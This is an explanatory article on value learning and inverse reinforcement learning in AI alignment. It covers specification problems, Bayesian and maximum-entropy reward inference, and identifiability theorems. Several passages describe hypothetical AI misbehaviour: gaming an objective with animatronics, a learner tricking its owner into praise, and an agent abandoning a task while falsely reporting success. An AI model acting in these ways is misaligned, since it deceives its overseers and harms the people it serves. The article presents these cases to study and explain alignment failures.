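# Value learning in AI alignment: inferring human values from behaviour, and how it can go wrong

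## What value learning proposes and why

Value learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Its supporters want to build systems that infer what people value, chiefly from what people do and say, and that act on the result. Designers usually specify an objective instead, which scores possible outcomes, and the system looks for actions that score well. This works in closed domains such as chess. Outside them, a capable system may find high-scoring actions that its designers never considered and would not accept, and nobody has yet written down an objective that covers everything people care about.

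In *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer. Its goal might be to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the person. That goal is already hard to specify, and it does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories across the biosphere or kidnapping people as test subjects. Designers could add a clause against each of these, but they can only prohibit actions that somebody has thought of.

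Soares accepted that a system intelligent enough to cure cancer would also know that nobody wanted any of this, but denied that the knowledge would help. People know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Knowing what somebody intends guides an agent's behaviour only if the agent's own goals refer to those intentions. A value learner is a system built to have goals that refer to them.

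### States, rewards and policies

Most formal work on value learning uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person or a thermostat. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five elements, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. A robot that tidies a study can illustrate these elements.

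$S$ is the set of states. Each state describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot stands and where every paper lies. $A$ is the set of actions open to the robot. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, a stack of paper that the robot grips may come up whole or scatter. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The reward function $R$ assigns each step a number that measures how good it is. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

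A policy, written $\pi$, says what the agent does in each state. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards, where "expected" means an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest value. Regret is the value an agent loses by following some other policy $\pi$, $V_{\pi^*}-V_\pi$. In value learning, the relevant regret is calculated with the true reward function, which reflects what people value, even when the system optimises a different one.

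A utility function is an older and more general notion than a reward function. It scores whole outcomes or histories, while a reward function scores single steps. Summing discounted rewards is one way to make a utility function. Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century treated value as an internal quantity rather than an external one, typically money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Transitivity, for example, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The theorem does not show that people meet these conditions.

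### Why an objective is hard to write down

Soares argued against hand-written objectives using two that researchers had seriously proposed. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent one that acts to maximise those recognitions. The best-scoring plan is to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Jürgen Schmidhuber hoped to instil curiosity and creativity by having an agent seek out new regularities that let it compress its sensory data. Soares pointed out that the agent could get a high score more easily by building devices that generate cryptographic secrets, showing itself long encrypted streams of very regular data, and then revealing the key.

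The trouble with Hibbard's objective is that it depends only on how many human-shaped objects appear happy, and ignores their average size and moral importance. In nearly all human experience, these objects are people, about two metres tall and morally important. But a system with an amount $M$ of material can make at most $M/m$ objects if each uses $m$, so it maximises the objective by choosing the smallest $m$ that still triggers the recogniser. Things that small and simple have little moral worth. Soares compared this with linear programming, where a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of possibilities, and quoted Russell's more general point that variables omitted from the objective often end up at extreme values.

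The theorem covers only linear objectives, and Soares extended it to others by intuition. But the argument about $M/m$ does not require linearity, only that an omitted variable competes with a counted one for the same resources, which is common.

Soares objected to fixing the objective with patches. Designers could require real humans if the system would build animatronics, and forbid drugs if it would then drug the humans, but each patch closes only one route. The system goes on maximising the same quantity, so it takes the nearest route still open. Designers also cannot count on having imagined every route. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, to produce an oscillating circuit. The circuit it produced used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

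These cases rest on a thesis that Soares took from Eliezer Yudkowsky and assumed without argument. It holds that human values are complex, meaning they cannot all be generated from a simple starting point, and fragile, meaning that getting one component wrong, such as giving freedom too little weight, could wipe out almost everything worth having. Complexity is enough to motivate value learning, since a hand-written list of many components will probably omit some. Fragility is a much stronger claim and deserves less confidence, because how far it holds depends on how hard the system optimizes. Soares called systems that optimize less hard a promising line of research but did not pursue them.

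Nobody can write an explicit rule that picks out cats in a video, but programmers can train systems to recognise them. Proponents of value learning suggest that programmers might similarly be able to train a system to recognise what is valuable.

### Dewey's value learner

The idea of inferring an objective from behaviour goes back to Russell (1998), who posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring an agent's reward function from its actions, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) considered what a highly capable agent should do with such inferences. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise its expected rewards, which differs from human goals. Dewey therefore defined value learners as agents that maximise an initially unknown utility function. Their designers must specify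 what counts as evidence about that function.

In a later formulation by Dewey, the agent picks the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid e,a)\ \sum_{u\in U}P(C(u)\mid w)\,u(w)$$

In the formula, $U$ is a set of candidate utility functions, and $C(u)$ is the statement that candidate $u$ is the correct one. For each possible world $w$, the inner sum averages the candidates' scores for that world, weighting each score by the probability that its candidate is correct there. The outer sum then averages over worlds, weighting each by its probability given the evidence $e$ and the action $a$. For example, a very trusting agent might take its programmers' word as final. In worlds where they have said that cake is better than death, it gives probability 1 to the utility function that ranks cake higher.

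The robot in the study sees papers covering the desk and considers two possibilities: the owner wants a clear desk, or the owner is working from the piles. It starts at even odds. Then the owner remarks that the room is a mess. The robot expects such a remark with probability 0.9 from an owner who wants the desk clear and 0.3 from one who is using the piles. By Bayes' rule, the first possibility now has probability $0.45/(0.45+0.15)=0.75$. These numbers are invented for illustration.

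| Action | Utility if the owner wants a clear desk | Utility if the owner is using the piles | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 10 | −40 | −2.5 |
| Box them in order | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave them | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The value learner boxes the papers, though boxing is not the best action under either candidate. A system that maximised only the likelier candidate would throw them away, with a regret of 44 if the owner was using them. Throwing them away becomes the best choice only when the probability of the first candidate exceeds about 0.91.

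If the robot could learn nothing more, it would behave like a machine whose fixed objective is the weighted average of the two columns. Russell makes this point in general form and adds that the equivalence no longer holds once further evidence can arrive. If the robot can ask the owner and get a truthful answer, and asking subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, then the expected value of asking is $0.75\times10+0.25\times4-1=7.5$. This is higher than the expected value of boxing, even though the calculation includes no rule about asking permission.

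The formula's result depends on the units of the utility functions, which is a weakness. Dividing every number in the second column of the same table by ten changes only the unit, so an owner who is using the piles still has exactly the same preferences. But throwing the papers away now comes out ahead, with 6.5 against 4.55 for the box. Utility functions do not come with a common unit, so somebody has to choose one. Dewey listed summing utility functions among the hard parts of the formula, along with representing the possible worlds and the candidates, and deciding whether a "correct" utility function is one that is true or one that people believe.

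In practice, a value learner differs from a reinforcement learner only if its designers define correctness well. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on value learning in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates the difference with an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, even by tricking the owner. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of which utility function is correct, and tricking the owner into saying it would make that evidence less reliable. But if the designers define $P(C(u)\mid w)$ so that the word itself settles which utility function is correct, the value learner also has an incentive to make the owner say it.

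### Where learning from data falls short

Bostrom's book brought value learning to a wider readership, and a year later Soares's report examined what learning values from labelled examples would require. In one such system, the learner builds a causal model of the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about, and acts to achieve the one it rates highest. People supply example outcomes that they have rated, and the system adjusts its own ratings to match.

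A training set can omit a dimension of value just as a written objective can. Soares retold a parable from machine learning about a classifier trained to detect tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on the test pictures but failed on new ones because it had learned to detect brightness. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on a cloudy day and the pictures of empty woods on a sunny one. Ratings that put happy people high and suffering people low leave the same kind of gap, because they fit both a preference for happy people and a preference for human-shaped things that proclaim happiness. Few people would think to include happy-looking animatronics with a low rating. The system could ask about whatever its data leave open, but it would have to know which gaps matter. Soares imagined a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks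 whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

A second difficulty arises when the system's model of the world changes. Programmers who want diamond might label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later replaces its atomic physics with nuclear physics, its model will contain protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic item called "carbon atom". The labels then refer to nothing, and the system may become indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely. Soares called this the ontology identification problem. It is harder for labels such as "happy" or "free", since nobody has defined them in terms of particles.

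Soares's alternative was to have the system model its operator and extract preferences from that model. Such a system might predict that people care more about brains than about breezes. Inverse reinforcement learning is an early form of this approach, but Soares thought existing versions were incomplete because people care about the world, not just what they observe of it. Suppose the operator must get a friend into hiding. One system takes the friend to safety, while another abandons the friend, falsely reports success and uses the resources it saved to make the operator's life nicer. The operator trusts the report and so observes a better life in the second case, but would be appalled to learn the truth.

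Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) states the proposal as three principles, which Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell counts inaction, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures as behaviour. The second principle departs from ordinary AI, where researchers had accepted since the 1980s that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but still treated the objective as known.

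### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much a system must learn depends on what people want to use it for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, separated two aims in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Ambitious value learning seeks a description of human values good enough for a very capable system to optimise without limit. Such a system could keep pursuing a person's goals after they die, and over months or years it might act quite differently from them because it had found a better way to get what they really want. Narrow value learning seeks only what someone wants within a limited task, such as to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones.

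Ambitious value learning is far harder. It has to answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and extend those answers to technologies and kinds of creature that nobody has encountered. Christiano doubted that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases, and could not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. Narrow value learning also has an obvious limit. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, but a system that keeps to its user's short-term goals would seem to leave those plans unused.

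Christiano nevertheless thought that researchers had dismissed the narrow aim too quickly. People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems, and a machine could pursue those ingeniously without settling any deep question about what is good. Narrow learning could also remove errors from people's deliberation, leaving them to work out their values at greater length. And people with competent assistants might form and carry out sophisticated plans themselves. The argument is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and Christiano conceded that the relation between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems was poorly understood. Part of the difficulty may also remain, because a system that keeps its users "in control" needs a robust concept of control, which is not obviously easier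 to learn than some of the values it was supposed to replace.

### Inference and imitation

A system might skip values and use imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce a person's actions in each state. If it succeeds perfectly, the learned policy is identical to the person's, so both have the same value $V_\pi$, whatever the true reward function is. The copy may be cheaper or faster, and it may happen to lose some of the person's random slips. But nothing in the training favours better decisions over worse ones, so nobody can expect it to do better than the person it imitates. That is good enough for many tasks, but not for finding a cure that no doctor has found.

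Inferring a reward function removes this ceiling, because the system can look for better ways to obtain what the person was after. But to do better than people, the system must recognise some of their actions as mistakes, and if it doesn't, it can do worse than an imitator. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose. If it then optimised that preference, it would lose on purpose whenever it could, while an imitator would lose only about as often as the player does.

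*Superintelligence 21* describes a course between the two that Christiano proposed. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. It can choose better actions than the overseer would unaided, since people can often judge a move they would not have found, but it is limited to what the overseer would approve. In chess, for example, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, even though the overseer is not always right.

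### The four parts of a value learner

A system that infers values and acts on them needs evidence about people, a model of how their values lead to their behaviour, an estimate of those values, and a procedure that optimises the estimate. The evidence can leave out the situations that matter most, including those that only a very capable system could bring about. The human model can misdescribe people, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses how complex the true relation between preferences and behaviour is. The same paper notes that several reward functions are typically compatible with one pattern of behaviour, so the estimate can be wrong even if the human model is right. Optimisation can turn a small error in the estimate into a large loss, because it favours whatever the estimate overrates. *The Importance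 of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that one large overestimate can be enough to cause significant regret.

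## Inferring a reward function from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a record of someone's actions. For example, an IRL algorithm might use a few weeks of observations of a person in their study to estimate how much they value a clear desk.

The record lists the states the person was in and the actions they took, but no rewards. The algorithm usually also receives the transition probabilities $P$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that counting recovers the person's policy if the record is long enough. The share of visits to state $s$ on which the person took action $a$ converges to $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that they take $a$ in $s$. Theorists therefore often assume the policy is known and study only what can be inferred from it about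 the reward function.

An algorithm cannot infer a person's reward function from their actions without a human model, which is an assumption about how what people value relates to what they do. Somebody who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee, or may dislike it and reliably choose what they dislike. According to Skalse and Abate, most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms use one of three models: the person always acts optimally, chooses better actions more often than worse ones, or maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

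A system needs people's reward function to predict or serve them when circumstances change, but not if it only has to copy them. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of his own field. People adapt their decision rules to the policies they live under, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do under a new policy. Their reward function can still predict their behaviour if it stays the same.

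### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, and assumed that the observed policy is optimal. Their condition for optimality uses the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')$$

A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a higher $Q^\pi$ than the one the policy takes. For a fixed policy, $Q^\pi$ is a linear function of the rewards, so this condition is a list of linear inequalities. Many reward functions satisfy all of them. Ng and Russell chose the one that makes the observed actions beat their alternatives by the widest margin:

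$$\max_R\ \sum_s\Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a)\Big]$$

They also had to limit the size of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the margin by ten. Standard linear programming can then find the answer. But the margin is only a way to choose among reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well, and there is no reason to think that people's true reward functions make their choices as clear-cut as possible.

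In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to avoid choosing. They described each state and action by a list of features $f(s,a)$. For a driver these might be speed, distance to the car in front and whether the car is on the hard shoulder. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals, $\mu(\pi)$:

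$$V_\pi=\theta\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If a learner's policy has the same feature totals as the expert's, it has the same value under every possible $\theta$, so the learner can do as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that matching features is enough for imitation but does not determine $\theta$. The guarantee also depends on the features covering everything the expert cares about. If the driver cares about cyclists and no feature represents them, the learner can match every total and still drive too close to them.

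Real demonstrations also contain mistakes. Margin methods require the expert's behaviour to score higher than every alternative, so they have no good way to handle a driver who occasionally misses a turn. Brian Ziebart and colleagues raised this objection, and later algorithms model choices as probabilistic.

### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian inference

The most common probabilistic human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

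$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. The odds of one action over another depend only on the difference between their values, multiplied by $\beta$, so people make large mistakes less often than small ones.

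In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this model for Bayesian IRL. Their method begins with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward function would have taken the observed actions:

$$P(R\mid \text{data})\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_t \pi_R(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The result is a distribution over reward functions rather than a single one, as Dewey's value learner requires. There are usually too many reward functions to list, so the algorithm samples from the distribution. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward function under one particular prior, which favours reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. The method's rule for breaking ties between reward functions is therefore an assumption about people's values.

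In the simplest example, a guest likes either tea or coffee, and each hypothesis starts at 50%. The liked drink has a reward of 1 and the other 0. With $\beta=1$, a guest who likes tea chooses it with probability $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$, and a guest who likes coffee chooses tea with probability 0.27. After one choice of tea, the probability that the guest likes tea is therefore 73%. Each further choice of tea multiplies the odds that the guest likes tea by $e$.

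| Observed choices | Probability of "likes tea" if $\beta=1$ | Probability of "likes tea" if $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One tea | 73% | 99% |
| Three teas | 95% | over 99.99% |
| Two teas and one coffee | 73% | 99% |

One cup of tea justifies mild confidence under the assumption in the middle column and near certainty under the one in the right-hand column. The guest did the same thing in both, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the assumed level of rationality.

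The last row can be used to check the assumption. A guest with $\beta=5$ picks the wrong drink only 0.7% of the time, so the probability of two teas and a coffee is about 1%, against 29% if $\beta=1$. An algorithm could use such inconsistencies to estimate $\beta$, but only because the example fixes the worth of the liked drink at 1. A guest with $\beta=1$ who values the liked drink at 5 behaves exactly like a guest with $\beta=5$ who values it at 1. The guest's choices depend only on the product of the two numbers, so observing more of them would not separate $\beta$ from the drink's value.

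### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) reached a similar formula from feature matching. Many random policies reproduce the expert's feature totals, and the researchers proposed taking the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. This choice adds as little as possible to what the data require. If actions have certain effects, the probability of a whole route $\tau$ is then

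$$P(\tau)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_t\theta\cdot f(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The algorithm finds the weights by repeating three steps. It computes the policy that the current weights imply, calculates the feature totals $\mu(\pi_\theta)$ that policy would produce, and moves the weights by a small multiple of $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)$, where $\mu_E$ is the expert's totals. If real drivers use motorways more than the simulated ones do, the weight on motorways goes up. The algorithm stops when the totals match, at which point the weights also give the observed actions their highest possible probability. Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data.

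When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 version is biased towards risk, because it treats the world's randomness as if the driver had chosen it. In 2010 the group replaced it with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. In this model, the person maximises expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of their policy. Skalse and Abate offer a rationale for modelling people this way. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because less can go wrong.

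The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose a driver can take three routes with equal total reward. Route A branches off at the first junction, while B and C share a road and separate at a second junction. Under Boltzmann rationality, the driver sees two equally good options at the first junction, so A has a probability of one half and B and C have a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third.

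Rawat and Rust consider the first result a defect of Bayesian IRL. It seems less of a defect if B and C differ only by a side street, since few drivers would turn towards a road twice as often because it forks later. Which model is better depends on how people choose, and an algorithm that uses the wrong model will adjust the inferred rewards to account for the mismatch with people's behaviour.

### The same model in economics

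Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. In the 1980s John Rust extended it to decisions with delayed consequences, such as when a bus company should replace an engine. In these dynamic discrete choice models, the person always picks the best option, but the researcher can't see everything that makes it best. The person chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a private and temporary reason for or against it. If these private reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choices have the same exponential form as in IRL.

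*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' model and the maximum-causal-entropy model are equivalent when their scales match. The same reward function produces the same policy in both, and so the same distribution of observed behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot tell from records of states and actions which model is true.

Whether the exponential formula describes changing wants or errors hardly matters for predicting behaviour, but it does matter for serving people. In the economists' model, a tea lover who orders coffee has a reason to want coffee that day, so a good assistant would bring it. In Bayesian IRL, the formula describes error, so the order is a mistake and the assistant might do better to bring tea. For one-off choices like this, the two accounts fit any record of orders equally well.

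The two fields also have different aims. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies. For example, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

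IRL researchers mostly want to train machines. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The model inferred preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using them improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This is narrow value learning, and it works well. The trips are plentiful, the roads change little, and a bad inference delays someone by a few minutes.

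### Why the answer is not unique

A person's actions don't uniquely determine their reward function, even if the person is perfectly rational and the record of their actions is endless. If every action in every state earns zero reward, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with a person who doesn't care about anything. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also doesn't change which policies are optimal.

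Potential shaping is harder to notice. It takes any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Shaping adds a bonus to the reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Suppose somebody walks home from work either directly or past a bakery, and $\gamma=0.9$. The shaped rewards in the table set $\Phi$ to 10 at the bakery and 0 everywhere else. The numbers are invented.

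| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work to home, directly | 5 | 5 |
| Work to bakery | 1 | $1+0.9\times10=10$ |
| Bakery to home | 5 | $5-10=-5$ |
| Total value of the direct road | 5 | 5 |
| Total value of the bakery road | $1+0.9\times5=5.5$ | $10-0.9\times5=5.5$ |

In the original column, the person mildly enjoys the bakery and likes getting home. In the shaped column, they love the bakery and hate the walk home from it. Both people take the bakery road and prefer it by exactly the same amount, so even their occasional mistakes would follow the same pattern.

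Cao and colleagues prove how much freedom this leaves under maximum causal entropy, writing $\lambda$ for the weight on entropy. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function then fits the observed policy and makes $v$ its value function:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 of the unknowns free. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $R=\lambda\log\pi$. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, but under it the person likes doing whatever they usually do and never looks ahead. Behaviour shows which actions a person finds more attractive, but not whether they want an action for its own sake or for what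 it leads to.

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state too, which makes it ambiguous in another way. If an action can lead to several states, only its average reward affects decisions, so a reward function can assign more to one of those states and less to another as long as the average stays the same. The reward for reaching a state that the action never leads to can be anything. They prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies determine the reward function up to these changes and potential shaping.

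An optimal policy determines much less about the reward function. Someone who always picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water never shows which they would choose if the tea ran out. If they occasionally made mistakes, they would reveal this by picking their second favourite more often than their third. Skalse and Abate prove that every world, except one with a single state and two actions, has reward functions that share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. A little noise in people's choices therefore makes their preferences easier to infer, provided that the algorithm models the noise correctly.

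### When the ambiguity does harm

The bakery example suggests that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since a robot choosing the route home would do equally well with either column. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made this idea systematic by comparing what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function with what each use of the function requires. Ambiguity causes trouble only where the use depends on something the data do not determine.

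Skalse and Abate prove that if people are Boltzmann-rational or maximise causal entropy, every reward function that fits their policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function does. The algorithm may therefore wrongly infer that somebody hates walking home from the bakery and still give the right advice. This result holds only if the human model is correct and the transition probabilities and discount factor are the same as when the people acted.

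The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose the bakery closes, and its road now leads home without a stop. The walker has never made that trip, so the record doesn't constrain its reward at all. Perhaps the trip is worth 4 to them, because it is a longer walk with no bread, and they would now take the direct road. A reward function that assigns it 10 fits the record just as well, and a robot using that function would lead them home by the longer road every evening.

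Skalse and Abate show that the problem can arise even when the person has tried everything. In their example, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it ends up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the reward for going right is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

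A small change in discounting can do the same. If $\Phi$ at the bakery is 100 instead of 10, the shaped rewards are 91 for reaching the bakery and −95 for leaving it, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the bakery road is still worth 5.5. At $\gamma=0.91$, the road is worth 5.55 under the original rewards but only $91-0.91\times95=4.55$ under the shaped ones, less than the direct road, because the bonus and penalty that $\Phi$ adds cancel only at $\gamma=0.9$.

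Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they are direct opposites. They relate this distance to the worst regret that could result from optimising one instead of the other. Their general theorems show that, whatever policy the algorithm observes, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds even if the transition probabilities have changed in only one state. It also holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next.

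These results concern what an algorithm can guarantee, not what it will usually do. The reward functions that cause the problem tend to look contrived, like the one that gives a reward of 91 for reaching a bakery, and a prior that favours simple reward functions would give them little weight. Inferred preferences have also predicted behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment would change behaviour. But a simple reward function can still be wrong. The rewards a self-driving car infers in a city may also partly reflect how city traffic responds to it, and the car may then drive badly on country roads. Ambitious value learning depends more than any other use on inferred rewards carrying over to new conditions.

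### Narrowing the possibilities

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In the bus example, that action is replacing the engine, because the researcher can look up what an engine costs. In the bakery example, knowing that the walk home from the bakery is worth 5 rules out the shaped column. Peter Lee and colleagues did the same in a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction online. They set the reward for stopping to zero, because a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it.

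Kang defends the assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right if the model is used only to predict behaviour while conditions stay the same, and Rawat and Rust are right if it is used to predict what happens after they change. If a researcher wrongly fixes the reward for walking home from the bakery at −5, the result is the shaped column, which predicts the walker perfectly until something changes. A researcher can look up the price of an engine, but it is hard to think of actions with a known value in every part of a person's life.

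Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the separation instead. Justin Fu and colleagues trained a neural network whose output consists of a reward and a shaping term, hoping that the shaping term would capture whatever depends on the environment. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot and disabled two of its legs. Using the learned reward, the robot developed a new crawling gait, while a robot that had learned by imitation failed completely. However, Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic effects, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

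More varied evidence can partly replace these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that watching people with the same reward function in two environments can determine that function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect their choices, provided the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Suppose rewards depend on which road the walker takes, not on where it leads. After the bakery closes, the bakery road earns 1 in the original column and 10 in the shaped one, compared with 5 for the direct road. If the walker now goes home directly, the shaped column is wrong.

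Cao and colleagues let rewards depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. This restriction matters because, without it, potential shaping has no effect on behaviour under any transition probabilities, so observing behaviour in different environments cannot reveal whether a reward has been shaped. For the same reason, the shaping does no harm unless the discount factor changes.

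*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of experts, and notes that one person in a changing environment could take their place. It also gives a weaker condition that is enough for good behaviour in new environments, even when the reward function remains uncertain. One negative result concerns exogenous variables, such as the weather, which people's actions do not affect. Their choices therefore cannot show how much they like sunshine for its own sake. This gap is harmless for an ordinary assistant, but a system powerful enough to change the weather would need to know how much people value sunshine.

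Even when two environments satisfy the theorem, Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the rewards if the environments are nearly alike. The approach also assumes that people want the same things in both environments and have fully adapted to each. Someone who has just moved to a new city may take detours because they are still learning its roads, and the algorithm would treat those detours as evidence of their preferences.

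### Acting on the reward functions that remain

Some ambiguity usually survives all this. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing algorithms respond by picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treating it as the true one. They give no estimate of how much this could cost. Lazzati and Metelli keep the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that fit, and choose the option $x$ whose worst possible loss is smallest:

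$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ L(r,x)$$

Here $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. When choosing a policy for a new environment, this loss is the regret. The worst-case loss of the best option also measures how uninformative the data are for the task. If it is small, the system can act safely without knowing which reward function is true, but if it is large, its developers should collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

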